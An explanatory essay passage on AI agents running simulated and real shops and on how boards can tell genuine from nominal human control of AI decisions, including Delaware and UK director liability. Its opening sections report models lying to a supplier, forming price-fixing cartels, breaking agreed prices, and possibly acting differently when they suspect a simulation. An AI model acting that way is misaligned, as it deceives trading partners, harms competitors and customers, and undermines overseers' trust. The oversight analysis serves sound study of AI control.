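Later models used similar tactics. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, had largely dropped such behaviour, so a company that upgrades its agent can't assume the new version will be as honest as the old one.

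*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) described a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

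The models might behave differently with real customers, especially if they suspected that these customers were simulated. Keeping a promise improved their score only if it brought in money within the year. A company needs its customers and suppliers to trust it for much longer than that, and it can be fined heavily for price-fixing. The instruction to maximise cash is therefore a poor description of what most boards want.

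The simulations also leave out much of what makes a decision strategic. Chen and colleagues represent the product by a single quality score and omit fundraising, security and legal compliance. CEO Arena has no lenders, labour market or regulators, and every company sells the same range of products. The agents make some lasting commitments, such as research projects and extra capacity, but they mostly set prices and budgets that they can change within a week. Their role is therefore closer to that of an operating manager whose strategy someone else has chosen.

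### Project Vend

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, using real money. The model, which went by the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff.

The shop started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800, according to Anthropic's own account. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let staff talk it into discounts. In a review, IntuitionLabs also attributes the early losses to discounts and other errors.

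Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as a business run by AI with no human input. In practice, Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, posed as the wholesalers it emailed. Claudius made the commercial decisions, but the experiment removed some of the difficulty of dealing with real suppliers.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models and better tools for tracking costs and stock, and it mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

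The second phase also added an AI chief executive to control Claudius, but this worked less well. When Claudius asked to treat customers more leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same family of models and probably shared a tendency to please customers, so the chief executive was a weak check on Claudius.

A newspaper's newsroom tried a similar arrangement, with one agent running a vending kiosk and another acting as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000, and their purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Futurism, these decisions ruined the business.

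### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, hired staff and chose what to sell.

The early mistakes were fairly ordinary for a new manager. KTVU reported scheduling problems and large, unnecessary orders. The shop had no window displays and too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that the products had no price tags and that employees apparently didn't know what everything cost.

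The pay difference SFist reported is more serious than the candles. In one small shop, it may come from differences between jobs or applicants, so it doesn't prove that Luna discriminates against women. But a human manager would have to explain the difference to the employees, and Luna's explanation might not be the real reason for its choice. Lower wages would also improve a score based on profit.

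Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. They had good reason for caution, because the same model went bankrupt in two of its three runs in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

Figures for the shop's revenue and losses are hard to find, so outsiders can't easily check that prediction. Even if the shop makes a profit, other retailers can't assume that theirs would too. SFist expects much of its business to come from tourists who want to see an AI-run shop, and Andon Market's website advertises its appearance on the front page of *The New York Times*, publicity that an ordinary gift shop couldn't count on.

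### How much did the AI decide?

Andon Labs' founders chose to open a shop, set its goal and committed to the premises for three years, the decisions that would be hardest to reverse. After signing the lease, the company let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to a company post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna had real authority over products, prices and hiring, while people kept formal authority over the whole venture. The shop's website nevertheless calls it "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner.

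Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* says that the founders handed over complete control and could sit back and observe. That may describe an ordinary day, but it doesn't show who steps in when something goes wrong. If one of the shop's human employees quietly cancels a bad order or tells a customer the right price, the agent, Luna, looks more capable than it is.

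A few human corrections can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions in a year, people reverse five of them, and the business reports a profit of $30,000. The AI made 99.5% of the decisions without correction. But if each of the other five would have lost $20,000, the business would have lost $70,000 without human help, which its publicity may not mention.

The results of an AI-run business are more informative if its operator records every human intervention, including corrected orders, extra money, changed instructions and hints given in conversation. The operator should also record what the AI was about to do each time and estimate what that would have cost. Without this record, even audited accounts would show only how well the people and the AI performed together.

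In July 2026, a company called Skyfall planned a more demanding experiment, in which it would buy an existing company and give an AI system authority over it. No results appear to be public. Running an established company would require abilities that running a new gift shop hardly does, because an established company already has lenders, experienced staff and customers who expect it to keep promises made before the AI was put in charge.

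## How can genuine control be told from nominal control?

A log of human interventions doesn't show whether people would have stepped in when it mattered. A chief executive who approves every AI proposal may have checked each one and found it sound, or may have checked none, and the log would look the same.

Suppose the retailer with 400 stores is considering buying an online furniture seller for £60 million. An AI system screened 200 companies, picked this one, valued it and drafted the proposal. The chief executive must now approve or reject it. Two accounts of human control help show what would make that approval genuine.

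### Responding to human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which is mainly about weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may press a button by reflex or lack the information to do anything else. They propose two conditions for meaningful control and consider both necessary.

Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if either were different. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

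The retailer's system could have a similar flaw. Suppose the chief executive wants steady profits without much debt, but the AI ranks companies by sales growth. If fast-growing companies were good purchases while borrowing was cheap, the ranking would look sensible on past deals. The retailer could raise the interest rate in the inputs and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the process can meet the condition only if the chief executive notices the problem and acts on it.

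The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it while overestimating the weapon.

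At the retailer, the analyst who set up the valuation model may know that it values companies with many returned goods poorly but think that approving deals is the chief executive's job. The chief executive accepts that responsibility but assumes the model handles returns well. In that case, nobody meets the tracing condition, even though the analyst knows about the flaw.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a decision good. A chief executive who knowingly overpays to run a bigger company is still in control. The person who meets the tracing condition doesn't have to be the one who signs. If the finance chief understands the model and accepts responsibility for its use, the purchase could be under meaningful human control even if the chief executive contributed nothing.

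### Four conditions for one person

To assess the chief executive individually, the account by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, is more useful. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and say that a person does this effectively if and only if they have four things:

- causal power, meaning that they can change the system or its effects;
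- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation and their options;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on a course of action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

The chief executive has causal power if refusing would stop the purchase. Refusal would still be a real option if withdrawing incurred a £1 million fee, though an unattractive one. Sterz and colleagues contrast such options with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If an AI agent has already sent the seller a binding offer, refusing is a pseudo-option for the chief executive.

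Epistemic access requires the chief executive to know which assumptions could ruin the deal, but not to have perfect knowledge. Self-control may be missing if the chief executive has taken a night flight and already read eight other papers that day. The chief executive's intentions are a problem if their bonus depends on total sales, because buying another company raises sales even when the price is too high.

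Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of each condition is enough, because contexts differ. That is reasonable in a definition, but a board also needs ways to check whether someone meets the conditions.

### Six tests

Each of the following tests gives some evidence of genuine control, and people can game all of them.

| Test | What a good result shows | How people can game it |
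|---|---|---|
| Would the outcome differ without the person's judgement? | Their review affects decisions | Make cosmetic changes to every proposal |
| Did they record a view before seeing the AI's? | Their starting point, and so how far they moved | Write something vague, or look at the AI's answer first |
| Can they state the strongest objection? | They understand the case | Ask a chatbot for an objection and memorise it |
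| Did they have time, information and standing to refuse? | Refusal was a real option | Block out hours in a diary and attach files that nobody opens |
| Do they catch planted errors? | They can recognise flaws of that kind | Reject anything odd, or learn what planted errors look like |
| Can the organisation run without the system for a week? | It has an alternative to accepting the AI's output | Choose a quiet week, or store up AI output beforehand |

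A chief executive who approves a good deal unchanged hasn't failed the test of whether the outcome would differ. Baum and Laux discuss a person who monitors a system carefully and rightly leaves it alone. That person doesn't change the output, but would have stopped a bad one. A company learns more from seeing how the executive handles a bad proposal.

A recorded first view matters because agreement with the AI is ambiguous. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, if a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. Cases where the two differ are more informative. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 such cases from 27 participants. Those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. The study is small and this analysis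 was exploratory, but the result is a good reason to record confidence alongside the first view, since directors who write "probably not, but I haven't looked at the returns" are likely to adopt whatever the AI recommends.

A first view may also be less independent than it looks. Baum and Laux give the example of a hospital doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped by years of using an AI warning system. Even when the doctor overrules the system, its way of assessing risk influences the decision. An executive who has read only AI-drafted acquisition papers for three years may have the same problem.

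Testing for genuine control means checking a person's time, information and standing, as well as their formal right to say no. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash. A person without real options may therefore lose the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires. To check standing, a board could ask whether anyone has refused an AI-backed proposal in the past year and what happened to them.

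A week without the system is a good test for pricing or stock orders, but few strategic decisions start and finish in a week. The retailer could instead have a team prepare one acquisition proposal a year without AI.

### Why override rates mislead

An override rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch an AI system's errors, though companies may be tempted to use it as a measure of control because overrides are easy to count. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers override 20. The override rate is 2% whether all 20 of those recommendations were wrong or none were.

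| Wrong recommendations caught | Good recommendations rejected | Catch rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | 0 | 40% | 2% |

Reviewers who picked 20 recommendations at random would catch one that was wrong on average, as in the top row. The reviewers in the bottom row made no bad overrides but still let 30 wrong recommendations through.

An override target would not solve this. If the company demanded a 10% override rate, reviewers could meet it by rejecting 100 recommendations at random. They would catch about five wrong ones and throw out about 95 good ones.

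Such figures are hard to interpret. For example, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that prison officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, an algorithm that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high risk reoffended.

The officials may be rubber-stamping the algorithm's ratings, but these two figures can't show whether they are. The 3.2% covers all of the ratings, while the 18% covers only the high-risk ones, and a prisoner who didn't reoffend may still have been a high risk. Judging the officials would require knowing which ratings they changed and whether they were right to change them.

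### Spotting errors and being willing to object

A reviewer can miss errors because they can't recognise them or because they are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a reviewer tells bad recommendations from good ones. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence of a problem they need before they object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

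*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative numbers. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer does no better than chance. The reviewer is reluctant to object when *c* is positive and ready to object when it is negative.

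In the middle row of the table, the hit rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20 (*z* = −0.84), and the false-alarm rate is 10 ÷ 950, or about 0.0105 (*z* = −2.31). This gives a *d′* of about 1.47 and a *c* of about 1.57. These reviewers can recognise bad recommendations fairly well, but they rarely object.

With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0, the reviewers would catch about 77% of the wrong recommendations but also reject about 23% of the good ones, or roughly 220. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose missing a wrong recommendation costs ten units and rejecting a good one costs one. The best criterion for these reviewers is about 0.44. They would catch about 31 of the 50 wrong recommendations and reject about 115 good ones, and the total cost would fall by a quarter, from 410 units to about 307. The company could achieve this by making it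 easier to object, even if the reviewers got no better at spotting errors.

The same change would do little for the reviewers in the top row. Their *d′* is 0, so any extra objections would be random. The company needs to give them better information or training, or replace them.

### Planting errors

These calculations assume that the company knows which recommendations were wrong, and it usually doesn't. It can test how well its reviewers check by planting known errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that scoring reviewers only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, and suggests placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

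In the acquisition proposal, someone could change the share of furniture that customers return from 28% to 8%, and leave in a true but surprising statement that the cheapest range is the most profitable. A good reviewer would question the 8% figure and accept the statement after checking it. Someone then has to correct the planted figure before the chief executive makes the real decision.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about a reviewer's true catch rate. If a reviewer catches none of 30 planted errors, the rate could still be nearly 10%, because someone who catches one error in ten would miss all 30 about 4% of the time. If the reviewer catches 15, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 69%.

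The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A reviewer who finds every wrong figure may still miss a false assumption about why customers buy furniture online. Reviewers who expect a test will probably check more carefully than usual, so the company should plant errors at unpredictable times over a long period.

### When there are only five decisions a year

A board that makes five strategic decisions a year makes too few to calculate how often it catches the AI's mistakes. If 10% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, the board will see one wrong recommendation every two years on average.

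The board can get more data by testing parts of decisions. An acquisition proposal might contain 60 checkable claims, so five proposals would contain 300. Planting errors among them would test how well directors and their staff check facts, but not whether they can judge if a purchase is wise.

The board can test directors' judgement using old proposals with the names removed and a crucial fact changed in some of them, so that a good deal becomes a bad one. If eight directors each assessed four such cases a year, privately and before any discussion, the board would have 32 answers. But the stakes would be lower than in a real decision, and directors might remember some of the deals.

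For each real decision, the board can keep a file containing:

- each director's view and confidence before reading the AI's recommendation;
- the strongest objection, in the words of someone who had to defend it at the meeting;
- what changed between the AI's draft and the approved version, and why;
- the facts that would make the board withdraw.

A director who wasn't involved in preparing the proposal could review the files once a year. Suppose in four decisions out of five, directors who had leaned against the AI's recommendation later supported it, and nobody could name a fact that had changed their minds. That wouldn't prove nominal control, since the AI may have made good arguments, but the board should find out what happened before the next purchase. With so few decisions, the board has to examine each case closely rather than rely on an average.

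### Judging first

One common remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly. One group saw the AI's assessment before judging, and the other judged first.

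Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly among people who saw it before they judged. But the other group had given their judgement before the advice could affect it, so the comparison is better evidence of the harm of seeing bad advice early than of whether people resist bad advice once they have their own view.

Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less often, though they still showed some automation bias. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, people who predicted defendants' behaviour both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first or not at all.

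The order of documents may matter in a similar way. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they read the summaries first, and often had no effect when they had already read the reviews. A board could easily put the target company's accounts ahead of the AI's summary.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that Buçinca and colleagues found people prefer and trust designs that don't require them to judge before seeing the AI's advice. Directors will probably skip this step unless the chair insists. Judging first can also lead to worse decisions when the AI is right, because people who commit to their own view may give good advice too little weight.

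### Written reasons for agreement

There is better quantitative evidence for asking people to give written reasons. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran a randomised experiment in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of which the researchers had deliberately made flawed. One, for example, cited an invented or misapplied theory. The researchers compared 129 students, some of whom only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to explain every choice in writing.

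| | No written reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

A rough calculation from these averages, counting the rejection of a flawed suggestion as a hit, gives a *d′* of about 0.5 without written reasons and 1.3 with them. The criterion changed much less, from about 0.6 to 0.4. The students with written reasons mainly got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, rather than just rejecting more.

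They still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. An executive who dislikes the exercise could have a chatbot write the reasons, which would remove most of the benefit. The chair can reduce this risk by having executives give their reasons aloud.

People have to give reasons for agreeing with an AI system's recommendation as well as for overriding it. Some organisations ask only for reasons to override. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may then fail to override when they should, because they would have to file a report. Requiring a paragraph for either decision means that agreeing is no longer easier than overriding.

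Asking the AI system to explain itself is not a substitute. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which explanations didn't help people use algorithms better and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more.

### Auditing what people approved

The errors that reviewers missed are among the approvals, though companies have a reason to audit overrides, since there are few of them and each one looks like a dispute. In the middle row of the override table, the 980 approved recommendations include 40 wrong ones. An independent expert who checks 100 of the 980 at random will find about four errors, which suggests about 40 in total. Reviewers caught another ten, so their estimated catch rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

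The estimate is imprecise because four errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a catch rate anywhere between about 9% and 48%. A bigger sample would narrow the range. The expert must also form a view without seeing the AI's reasoning, or they will repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

Audits can measure missed errors, but there is less evidence that they improve reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Someone who expects a colleague to check their approvals may therefore be more careful, though this is only indirect support for audits. There is also some evidence that training helps. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people notice errors later, while Green cites evidence that training can reduce but not remove automation bias.

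### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems acceptable. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty set limits on decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies expected.

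In his view, the rules then cause two further problems. They give officials and the public a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that it wouldn't trust on its own. They also move blame to the people who operate the algorithm. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time.

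Green finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they can't change any. A company makes the same mistake if it records in its minutes that AI "informed but did not determine" an acquisition and nobody can say what difference the AI made.

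An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* supports the point about false security. People were more willing to use an algorithm's estimates if they could adjust them, and more confident in the resulting decisions, but human involvement made those decisions less accurate.

There are good replies to Green. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators did find errors in automated systems. They also describe a method in which the software offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the software uses it; otherwise, a person chooses from the list. For some tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose freely. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*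 also found that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task.

These replies show that human oversight can work, but they don't refute Green's argument that a rule requiring it won't make it work. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight is effective, and then get public approval. The retailer's board could similarly refuse to use the acquisition system until managers have shown how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

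A system that is wrong 5% of the time may be worth using if reviewers catch 80% of its errors, but not if they catch 2%. Green therefore goes too far when he says that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped.

His point about blame needs adjusting for companies, because a chief executive can cancel the system, while the operators he describes had little power over it. At the retailer, the scapegoat is more likely to be an analyst who had only an afternoon to check the AI's valuation.

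### Monitoring instead of approving everything

Because routine approval is a weak form of control, several 2026 papers propose changing what the overseer does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the drift into automatic approval "approval fatigue" and argues that oversight has to be designed around the person who does it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people can't approve every action in a long, complex chain and recommends human decisions at set points chosen by risk and reversibility.

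Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared monitor with the power to intervene can be a better overseer than someone who approves decisions perfunctorily. They also argue that a person who has to approve each decision becomes part of the process they are supposed to check. This keeps them familiar with the work, but they may lose the critical distance that oversight needs.

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours to check 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. If they review every one, they have 2.4 minutes for each and might catch 10% of the errors, or five. If they spend 24 minutes on each of 100 recommendations, they might catch 80% of the errors among those. If those 100 include 30 of the wrong recommendations, the reviewer catches 24. A random 100 would include about five wrong ones, and the reviewer would catch about four, fewer than by reviewing everything. Reviewing a selection is better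 only if the company has a good way of choosing what to review. The uncertainty an AI reports is a poor guide to errors it doesn't recognise.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops recorded people's experience and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

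In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They divide this work among people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many outputs, and people who enforce rules and contracts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and how the situation recovers, rather than whether the software has an approval button.

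Irreversible actions still need approval in advance, which can hold up other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, so that everything else can continue and the company has less reason to cut back on oversight.

The furniture acquisition needs both kinds of oversight. The chief executive should approve the purchase before anyone signs, because the retailer can't easily reverse it. But reading that proposal carefully won't show whether the AI was right to reject the other 199 companies. Someone else could re-examine a sample of the rejected companies each quarter, starting with those the retailer's own managers would have shortlisted. That person should have the power to reopen the search before the retailer makes an offer.

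## Who may legally decide, and who is liable?

A company can let an AI system make many of its decisions, but it can't make the system a director or make it pay for a mistake. Delaware requires every director to be a human being. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). When a decision goes wrong, the company usually pays and its directors seldom do. A draft Delaware law would change part of this by letting an AI agent manage a new kind of company.

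### What a Delaware board can hand over

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires each director to be a natural person, which rules out companies and software. It also requires a company's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction. The second option lets a board leave most decisions to staff, who may use AI to make them.

A board can't give up its judgement altogether. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to enforce an agreement that committed directors to vote as shareholders' agents decided. If a board promised to follow every recommendation of an AI system, a court would probably object for the same reason. Some decisions, such as mergers and the sale of substantially all the company's assets, also need the board's own approval.

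If the retailer with 400 stores were a Delaware company, its board could probably let an agent end five leases a year under a written rule. The board would find it harder to defend letting the agent run all the stores with only a quarterly report to the board, and the agent couldn't sell them all on its own authority. These are inferences from cases about people, because no Delaware court appears to have ruled on how much a board may delegate to AI.

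Legislators could change the rule that directors must be natural persons. Rhee (2024) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the law could make an AI a legal person, as it did with companies, and that the AI could then serve as a director or manager. But Rhee is writing about an AI that has become self-aware, and there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

### Is an AI system an expert?

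Directors can't investigate everything themselves, so section 141 protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects them when they rely in good faith on advice from any other person, if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and the company chose that person with reasonable care.

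An AI system probably doesn't qualify as an expert under this rule, because it isn't a "person". Delaware's general definition of that word covers companies and partnerships as well as individuals, but doesn't mention software. The draft law on AI-managed companies adds AI agents to its definition of "person", but only where the word refers to the company's manager. Its drafters evidently didn't think the general definition was enough to include them.

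The directors may still be protected if the AI's work reaches them through someone who does qualify. Suppose the finance chief presents an AI system's valuation of the online furniture seller. The directors can rely on it as the finance chief's report if they reasonably believe the finance chief stands behind the figures. If they know that nobody checked the figures, their claim to good faith is much weaker. A director who asks a chatbot for advice on a private account, as many in the Norwegian survey did, gets that advice without an officer presenting it, and from a tool the company never chose.

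The AI's supplier is a company and therefore a legal person, but its expertise is likely to be in software, which wouldn't make it an expert on whether a retailer should buy a furniture business.

*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance pay, set out how shareholders can defeat the reliance defence. They can show, for example, that the directors didn't really rely on the expert, that the company chose the expert carelessly, or that a problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. A board that relied on AI advice would be better placed to use this defence if it had first tested the system on the board's own past decisions.

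The best-known case of a careless approval is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company after a meeting of about two hours, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without a written valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, although the sale price was well above the market price. A board that approves an acquisition after reading only an AI summary would leave a similar record of its decision.

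The year after that judgment, Delaware began to let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and large companies commonly do so. The waiver doesn't cover bad faith or disloyalty. A director who carelessly approves a bad AI recommendation is therefore unlikely to pay for it personally, so the threat of damages gives directors little reason to check AI recommendations.

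### The duty to watch for risks

Directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Gadinis (2026), in teaching slides on AI and corporate law, summarises the current rule as a duty to maintain systems that monitor the risks most critical to the company's mission. A board that doesn't try to set up such systems is disloyal, not just careless, so the waiver doesn't protect it.

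In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The court let the claim go ahead because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that makes only food.

By analogy, an AI agent that sets all of a retailer's prices is probably critical to its business, while a chatbot that tidies up meeting minutes probably isn't. This remains a prediction because no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

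Gadinis expects product safety to become a larger part of the board's duty. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user. Gadinis argues that a board can't dismiss such a verdict as ordinary business risk. The same would apply to the boards of companies that deploy AI agents if juries reach similar verdicts about those agents.

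A board can easily satisfy its Caremark duty with only nominal control over its AI systems. Directors are liable mainly when they fail to set up monitoring or knowingly ignore what it finds. A board that receives a quarterly report on its AI systems has at least tried to monitor them, even if the directors don't understand the report.

### The UK's approach

British law is somewhat stricter about a director's own judgement. Under the Companies Act 2006, at least one of a company's directors must be a natural person. The others may be companies, but an AI system is neither, so it cannot be a director. Each director must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director who approves every AI-drafted list without reading it could breach these duties even if the board has never formally delegated anything.

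The Act has no general reliance rule like Delaware's, so courts decide whether a director's trust in someone else was reasonable. The leading case, *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, followed the collapse of Barings bank after one trader's losses. The court accepted that directors may delegate and may trust competent staff to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise and know enough about the business to do so. A director who doesn't know what the retailer's lease agent is allowed to sign would struggle to meet that standard.

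A UK company also can't excuse its directors in advance from liability for negligence, although shareholders can forgive a breach afterwards and insurance can cover some of the cost. On paper, a UK director risks more from a careless approval than a Delaware director.

### What outsiders can claim

Customers, suppliers and landlords can normally sue the company without working out which director was at fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that bereaved travellers could claim a discount after the flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

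The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. A company that benefits from an AI system's promises to customers can't disown the ones it regrets. If the retailer's lease agent emails a landlord an unauthorised offer, the retailer may also have to honour it, especially if the landlord had good reason to think the agent was authorised to make it.

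### Two AI systems with official titles

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's largest state companies, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board in 2025 and gave it voting rights. Birchall reports that, according to the fund's chief executive, SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says Kazakh law doesn't allow the appointment, and a 2026 filing describes SKAI's seat as a pilot.

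An AI board member can vote on every item and still rarely change the outcome. On a hypothetical board of eight humans and one AI, the AI's vote changes the outcome only if the humans split four to four. That would happen 27% of the time if each human voted at random. But boards usually agree, and if each human had a 95% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, the AI would decide about one vote in 2,800.

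SKAI could have more influence through what it tells the other members before they vote. To measure that, the fund would have to record their views before and after they see SKAI's, and no such record appears to be public. The legal dispute also gives the fund a reason to ensure that no decision depends on SKAI's vote, since an opponent could challenge one that did.

Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that the law can't hold a bot personally responsible and that nobody can vouch that it is "fit and proper" to sit on a board. If SKAI votes for a disastrous investment, the human directors are still answerable for the result. Pippa Begg, whose company Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, calls a formal vote for AI "a dangerous leap", although she expects AI will one day interrupt meetings with objections.

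In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's public services website, as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. However, the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so formal authority stayed with a human politician.

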